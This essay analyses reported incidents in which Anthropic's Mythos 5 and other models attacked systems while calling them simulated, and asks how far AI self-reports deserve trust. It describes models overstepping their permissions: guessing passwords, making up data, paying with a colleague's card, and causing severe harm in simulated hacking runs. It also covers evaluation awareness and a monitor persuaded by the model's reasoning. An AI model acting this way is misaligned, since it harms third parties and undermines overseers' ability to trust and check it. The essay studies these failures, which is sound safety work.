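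The excuse that nothing was real appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in tasks that used imitation websites. Faults in some of these tasks made the intended solution unavailable, and the model tried things like guessing passwords or making up data. In one, it paid with a colleague's credit card on the grounds that it was in a sandbox anyway. The excuse became rarer during training, although it was more common in Mythos 5 than in most other recent models.

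In those tasks the model was right that the websites were simulated. Anthropic suggests that so much practice in simulations may bias models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are uncertain. That could explain a strong prior, but not the further step of treating reckless behaviour as acceptable in a simulation.

A comparison between two versions of Mythos 5 gives firmer evidence. Both started from the same point midway through training, but one got more practice on impossible tasks, where the only way to earn reward was to accept failure. Anthropic then scored biased reasoning in twelve test scenarios from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The average was about 5.2 at the starting point, 2.8 for the version with extra practice and 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left out early versions of the impossible tasks because it suspected they made the model lazy, and it now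 considers leaving them out a mistake.

The extra practice rewarded the model for deciding to stop, and its reasoning improved too, as one would expect if the bias had supported the decision to continue. But bias can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 all averaged somewhat worse than Mythos 5 on the same scale, yet did serious harm much less often in a simulated hacking exercise that Anthropic built.

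### Newer models

Anthropic ran a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 had called the whole environment simulated. In the other 24%, it had accepted that the systems were real but said that the people were bots or actors.

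The exercise really was a simulation, so the models that said so were correct, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems. The newer models called it a simulation less often than Mythos 5. They were also less likely to do serious harm when they did call it one, which suggests that their decisions improved as well as their verdicts. They did not improve everywhere. On the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined to proceed, while Mythos 5.1 declined about 75% of the time.

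Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in replays of the British incident, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. Anthropic and the British institute disagree about why newer models do better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two possible explanations as improved training and awareness of being tested. If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, it might still attack a target it considers real, or one it considers simulated but unobserved.

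An outside investigation may resolve some of this. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to examine the four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's staff. It does not seem to have published any findings on them by 5 November 2026. METR did publish a report that day on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this is separate from its work on the hacking incidents.

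## Whether a model's reports should be discounted

Mythos 5 described real systems as simulated for most of a long attack, and its developer at first took it at its word. A natural reaction is to stop believing what models say about their own situation, and the split between belief and decision seems to supply an argument for doing so:

1. Desire is not a proper guide to belief.
2. Training rewards some statements about tests and behaviour whether or not they are true.
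3. So something like desire has shaped those statements.
4. So listeners should discount them.

The conclusion is often right, but the split does surprisingly little to support it.

### What the split contributes

Premise 1 is about how beliefs ought to be formed, so it can't settle whether a listener should discount a report for wishfulness. That depends on how beliefs are actually formed. The premise could be true if everyone's beliefs followed the evidence, and then nobody would need to make that discount, but it could also be true if nearly everyone believed what they liked.

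Rejecting the premise wouldn't make reports more reliable either. Rinard describes a gravely ill patient who is more likely to survive if she believes she will recover. Even if Rinard is right that the patient should believe this, her doctor learns little about her chances from her confidence, because she would have been confident whatever her evidence was. Pragmatists may even have more reason than evidentialists to discount what people say. An evidentialist who knows that a speaker is rational and honest can infer that her statement reflects her evidence, but a pragmatist can't infer this if the belief would have been useful to the speaker whatever the evidence was.

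Both the argument and defenders of the split rely on the factual claim that wanting something to be true is not generally a sign that it is true. If training had inclined a model to say "this is a test" only during tests, that inclination would make its reports more accurate.

### Whether reward tracks truth

Premise 2 is most plausible for *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people's ratings of a model's answers determine the reward. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which measures truth, so under this training "truth carries no gradient".

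That is too strong, because raters who know the answer to a question can mark down a false answer, and when a program checks the model's work, a false belief about the code usually lowers its reward. *Machine Bullshit* supports a weaker claim, since it found that training on user satisfaction roughly halved the association between a model's claims and its information. The models in that comparison were small, fairly old versions of Llama, so the size of the effect may be different in current systems. Anthropic found that biased reasoning did not become more common during training.

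Yet a report can be uninformative even if training never rewarded a false statement. If a model was trained only on simulated servers and was rewarded for saying they were simulated, those statements were true, so premise 2 is false of it. But it may still call a real server simulated. Its reports would be informative only if training had included both real and simulated servers and rewarded different statements about each.

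### Two models that say the same thing

Step 3 infers "something like desire" from rewarded statements. But a model can learn to make a statement out of habit, and selection can make statements unreliable even when no speaker has a motive. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne 2015) points out that a juror may discount an expert witness because a lawyer chose him for his opinion, even if the expert is unbiased. Reward also selects among a model's attempts, making some more likely and others less likely.

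A more serious problem is that premise 1 is about beliefs, while the conclusion is about statements. Imagine two models, each of which says "this is a test" in 95% of tests and 90% of real use:

| | Concludes "test" internally | Says "test" |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted belief | 95% of tests, 90% of real use | 95% of tests, 90% of real use |
| Distorted report | 75% of tests, 50% of real use | 95% of tests, 90% of real use |

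The model with the distorted belief always reports its conclusion, while the model with the distorted report does so only 20% of the time and otherwise writes "this is a test" out of habit. In tests, for example, the second model concludes that it is being tested 75% of the time, so it writes "this is a test" in 80% + 20% × 75% = 95% of cases.

Someone who sees only the models' statements should discount both models equally, but the difference between them matters to anyone who wants to improve the reports. If both models were perfectly honest, the second would state 75% and 50%, while the first model's statements would not change. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied models that produce statements they believe to be false. The best methods they found were further training on general examples that discourage deception, and prompts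 that encourage honesty. Like confession training, these methods are better suited to correcting distorted reports than distorted beliefs.

A model can also fail to report an internal state that affects its behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) put a model into an internal state associated with pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and a probe could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. The model could also learn to name the state without error. But when simply asked, in various ways, it reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, with one exception, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points. For a state like that, "I notice nothing unusual" has a likelihood ratio close to 1. These results don't show that the model felt anything.

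### When an origin is a reason for doubt

Arguments like the one from step 3 to step 4, which try to undermine a belief or a report by explaining where it came from, are called *debunking arguments*. Such explanations are easy to find and often give no reason for doubt. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, observes that someone may believe a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. His memory of the name causes his belief and is also good evidence for it. Even a cause that is not evidence for a belief may leave it undamaged. White would not believe that the philosopher David Hume was born in 1711 if he had never studied philosophy. His choice of subject has no bearing on when Hume was born, but it gives him no reason to doubt the date.

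Training is a cause of everything a model says, including what it gets right, so the fact that training produced a statement is not enough reason to discount it.

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) tries to say what more it takes. She calls an influence on a belief *irrelevant* if it doesn't bear on whether the belief is true. In her main example, you watch a video in a laboratory and then read some data about pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients. The data convince you that it works, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then email you to say that half of the participants saw videos with hidden cues that led them to find the data compelling. The experimenters can't tell you which half you were in.

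You can't reassure yourself by recalling how good the data looked, because they would have looked good to you either way. Vavova's principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it, meaning a reason that doesn't rely on the belief or on the arguments for it. The mere possibility of error is not enough. The experimenter, like anyone, might also have been primed at some time without knowing it, but she has no evidence that she was, whereas you have evidence of a 50% chance that you were.

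White argued that irrelevant influences are troubling only insofar as they reveal actual or possible disagreement. Vavova replies that everyone might share the same bias, which would be worrying even though nobody disagreed. Copies of one language model, and perhaps models from different developers, may have learned the same habit. If so, their agreement that a server is simulated would give little reassurance that they are right.

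Vavova says that nothing general can be said about how far to revise. With some assumptions, the odds form of Bayes' rule gives an answer. Suppose that people who were not primed find the data convincing 80% of the time if pet therapy works and 20% of the time if it doesn't, while primed people always do. Before the email, your conviction has a likelihood ratio of 4. After it, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{0.9}{0.6} = 1.5$$

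If you started at even odds, your credence that the therapy works should fall from 80% to 60%, but you have been given no reason to think that it doesn't work.

Some philosophers hold that people should give arguments the weight they really deserve, even when there are signs that bias has affected their judgement. Worsnip argues against this view in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, but it has some appeal for a person who has the arguments in front of her and happens to have assessed them correctly. It has much less appeal for a listener who has only somebody else's conclusion, because she has to rely mostly on the speaker's reliability. Debunking arguments are therefore stronger when they concern reports.

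Ballantyne gives an example from David Christensen. At a music contest, you are convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel, but the man beside you says the opposite. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion because parents tend to be biased about their children, a reason that doesn't depend on your own view of the performances. But if he is also a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism, you may no longer have grounds to call him biased. On this approach, you can discount an opinion as biased only if you have reason to think that some factor tends to bias judgements of that kind and is present in this case, and you know of nothing that counteracts it.

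Ballantyne warns against inferring that someone must be biased because he is wrong and is neither ignorant nor stupid. When Mythos 5 called real systems simulated, this showed only that it was wrong. The evidence of bias came from elsewhere, such as separate copies of the model that interpreted the same outputs differently.

### Measuring the discount

A likelihood ratio avoids having to decide whether a report is trustworthy or not. Take either of the two models above, and suppose that a conversation is as likely to be a test as to be real:

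| Statement | In tests | In real use | Likelihood ratio | Resulting credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This is a test" | 95% | 90% | 1.06 in favour of a test | 51% that it is a test |
| "This is real" | 5% | 10% | 2 in favour of real use | 67% that it is real |

Hearing "this is a test" raises the listener's probability that the conversation is a test from 50% to only 51%, so she may as well ignore it. Hearing "this is real" doubles the odds that the conversation is real, so that statement is useful evidence even though it comes from the same model with the same bias.

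The reason is clearest for the model with a distorted report. Before its habit developed, it said "real" in 50% of real conversations and 25% of tests, a ratio of 2. The habit then replaced its verdict in a share *b* of all cases, whatever the truth was. Both rates fell by the same factor, which cancels:

$$\frac{(1-b)\times 0.50}{(1-b)\times 0.25} = 2$$

The ratio for "this is a test" fell from 1.5 to 1.06. The habit did not change the weight of "this is real", but it made that report rarer. If half of the conversations are tests, the listener now hears "this is real" in 7.5% of all conversations, down from 37.5%.

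A report against the speaker's apparent interest can therefore count for more than one that serves it. If Aksel's father says that Kirsten was better, his report deserves weight, and it may even be better evidence than an impartial neighbour's if he would concede only when the difference was obvious. Conversely, Worsnip explains that a belief's convenience is some evidence of motivated reasoning, because convenient beliefs are what we would expect motivated reasoning to produce. The evidence is stronger when convenient beliefs form a pattern, as when a judge's readings of the law keep matching her politics, because the alternative explanation is a long run of coincidences.

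Before relying on this, a listener has to know where the speaker's interest lies, and with a model the listener has to guess what training rewarded. An admission seems to go against the model's interest, but training also rewards models for agreeing with people, and the research model admitted bias in reply to a leading question. A model rewarded for confessing might also confess too readily.

Repetition can also make weak evidence look strong. If 40 statements of "this is a test" were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, they would raise even odds to about 90%. But when one habit produces them all, the fortieth adds almost nothing to the first. A monitor that reads a long chain of thought can easily treat such statements as independent, and so can the model when it reads back its own notes.

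All of this depends on knowing the rates, and researchers can estimate those only from cases where they know the truth. The rates may not carry over to other settings, so one measured in short chats may be badly wrong 20 hours into a hacking exercise. Konrad, in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, altered the activations of three open models and asked them to report on emotion-like states. Misleading examples in the prompt pulled the reports towards the examples' answers. He concludes that such reports are evidence about how a model behaves in a particular prompt environment, and recommends varying that environment while keeping the internal alteration fixed. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites a similar finding, that whether self-reports predict behaviour depends on whether researchers ask for them in the context where the behaviour occurs.

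### Four reports

"This is a test" is a claim about the world outside the model, and the people running a test usually already know whether it is one, so they have little need of the model's opinion. But the statement can still be good evidence about what the model will do next. In Anthropic's simulated replication of the Mythos 5 attack, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. A monitor should therefore give the statement little weight as evidence about whether the servers are real, and a good deal of weight as a sign that the model may be about to do something reckless. The monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded did roughly the opposite, treating the statement more as evidence about the servers than as a warning.

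A model's report that "I am authorised" is poor evidence because permission comes from its instructions or the system's owner, and nothing inside the model can change whether it was granted. The listener's best course is to ask what the claim is based on. If the model can point to a sentence in its instructions, the listener can read that sentence and no longer needs the report. If it can't, even 95% confidence is very weak evidence. Anthropic notes that the instructions in all four of its incidents didn't specify which systems were in scope, so Opus 4.7 had no such sentence to point to. The claim was also convenient, since without permission the model would have had to stop. A report that "I may not be authorised" deserves more attention. It need not be very probable to justify a pause, because checking with the owner takes little effort compared with the harm of attacking a stranger's database.

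A model that says "I followed the instructions" is describing something it has already done, and there is usually a record to check. When the record is too long for anyone to read, the model's report is useful, whether it reports compliance or a violation. Suppose that a model says it complied after 95% of the runs in which it did and 22% of those in which it didn't, and otherwise says it broke the instructions. A report of compliance then has a likelihood ratio of about 4.3. If the model complies in four runs out of five, that report raises the listener's credence that it complied from 80% to about 95%. A report of a violation has a ratio of about 16 and raises the listener's credence that the model broke the instructions from 20% to about 80%.

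A supervisor who asks only when something looks odd should be less confident after the same reassurance, because a violation was more likely to begin with. If the chance of a violation was 50%, the reassurance raises her confidence that there was none to only 81%. The errors that remain will also tend to be those the model can't detect, such as Opus 4.7's assumption that it had permission.

When a model says "I will behave well", it is making a prediction, so there is no record to consult, and the model might seem better placed than anyone else to make it. The evidence for this advantage is mixed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models could, but it also cites a study of judgements about language in which similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage.

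*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) is more discouraging. It asked models how often they would behave in certain ways, and how often a capable AI assistant in general would. For behaviours that would be harmful if frequent, models gave themselves rates 0.15 lower than they gave the general assistant. A listener could correct for flattery of a known size, but generic answers are harder to correct for. If every model describes itself in much the same terms, the description can't help anyone tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Differences between models accounted for about 97% of the reliably measurable variation in tests of how models act as agents, compared with about 4% in tests of capability. Generic answers are therefore least useful on questions of conduct, which are the ones an operator would most like answered specifically.

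This report is also partly self-fulfilling, because what a model has written affects what it writes next. Suppose it behaves well in 70% of runs without a promise and 80% of runs with one. The promise might improve its behaviour, or the model might be more likely to promise in runs that would have gone well anyway. Experimenters could find out by inserting the same promise into randomly chosen runs. If the model behaves well in 80% of those too, the promise improves its behaviour. The listener can then expect good behaviour in 80% of the runs that contain the promise, but she has learned nothing about how the model behaves when nobody asks it to promise. Mythos 5 was much less likely to obey a reminder about scope after three turns of its own activity, and the effect of a promise might fade in the same way.

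### Distrust, trust and weighing each case

Some writers would discount all self-reports. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons for discounting what models say about their experiences, thoughts and emotions. The first is that models learned from human text full of such descriptions. The second is that, on Shanahan's account, a model plays characters, so the same model can play one that claims to be conscious and another that denies it. Both arguments concern where the reports come from, and they are strongest where nobody can check whether the reports are true. For example, no one can measure how often a model falsely reports pain without an independent way to establish whether it feels any.

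Researchers can check some reports, such as whether a server was real or a model deleted a file. Complete distrust of such reports wastes information, because it would discard both "this is real" and "this is a test" and ignore a confession that raised the probability of a violation from 20% to 80%. To extend checking to inner states, Perez and Long suggested training models to introspect accurately on questions whose answers a computer can verify, and comparing their reports with internal measures. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the field is still far from achieving reliable reports in this way.

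The opposite policy is to believe a model unless there is a particular reason not to. People treat each other this way, and Ballantyne points out that anyone who tried to check every piece of testimony would get hopelessly bogged down. A model working for 20 hours may make thousands of statements, most of them about things like which file it just opened. Training does little to encourage false statements about such things, and errors would soon show. Smolin and Wilder's results also suggest that capable models' stated probabilities are usually a fair guide to their other outputs. Default trust works badly when a statement is convenient, is hard to check and is used to justify a harmful act. Anthropic's July account of its incidents relied on statements with all of these features.

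Weighing each report by its likelihood ratio avoids both mistakes, but it takes work, and the listener can abuse it. Ballantyne argues that people have good reason to debunk others less often than they would like, and calls for more principled methods of assessing bias in others and in ourselves. Developers have interests too. It was fairly convenient for Anthropic to conclude that its models had sincerely mistaken real systems for simulated ones, since this made the incidents look more like an operational failure. On Worsnip's argument, that convenience was a reason for caution, although Anthropic attributes the error to its haste to disclose. The company's later statement that its models had reasoned in a biased way was much less convenient, so it deserves more weight.

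Despite this reversal, Anthropic still says it trusts the chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It admits that both depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting this honestly, and that answers often differ with the wording of the question, as with "What's going on?" and "Are you connected to the real internet?"

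This is less inconsistent than it sounds, since a doctor may prefer a familiar thermometer that reads slightly high to a new scanner whose faults are unknown. But experience in interpreting a source is different from evidence that the source is accurate. Anthropic's most useful results came from comparing what the model said under different conditions, such as when it was told that no operator would read its answer.
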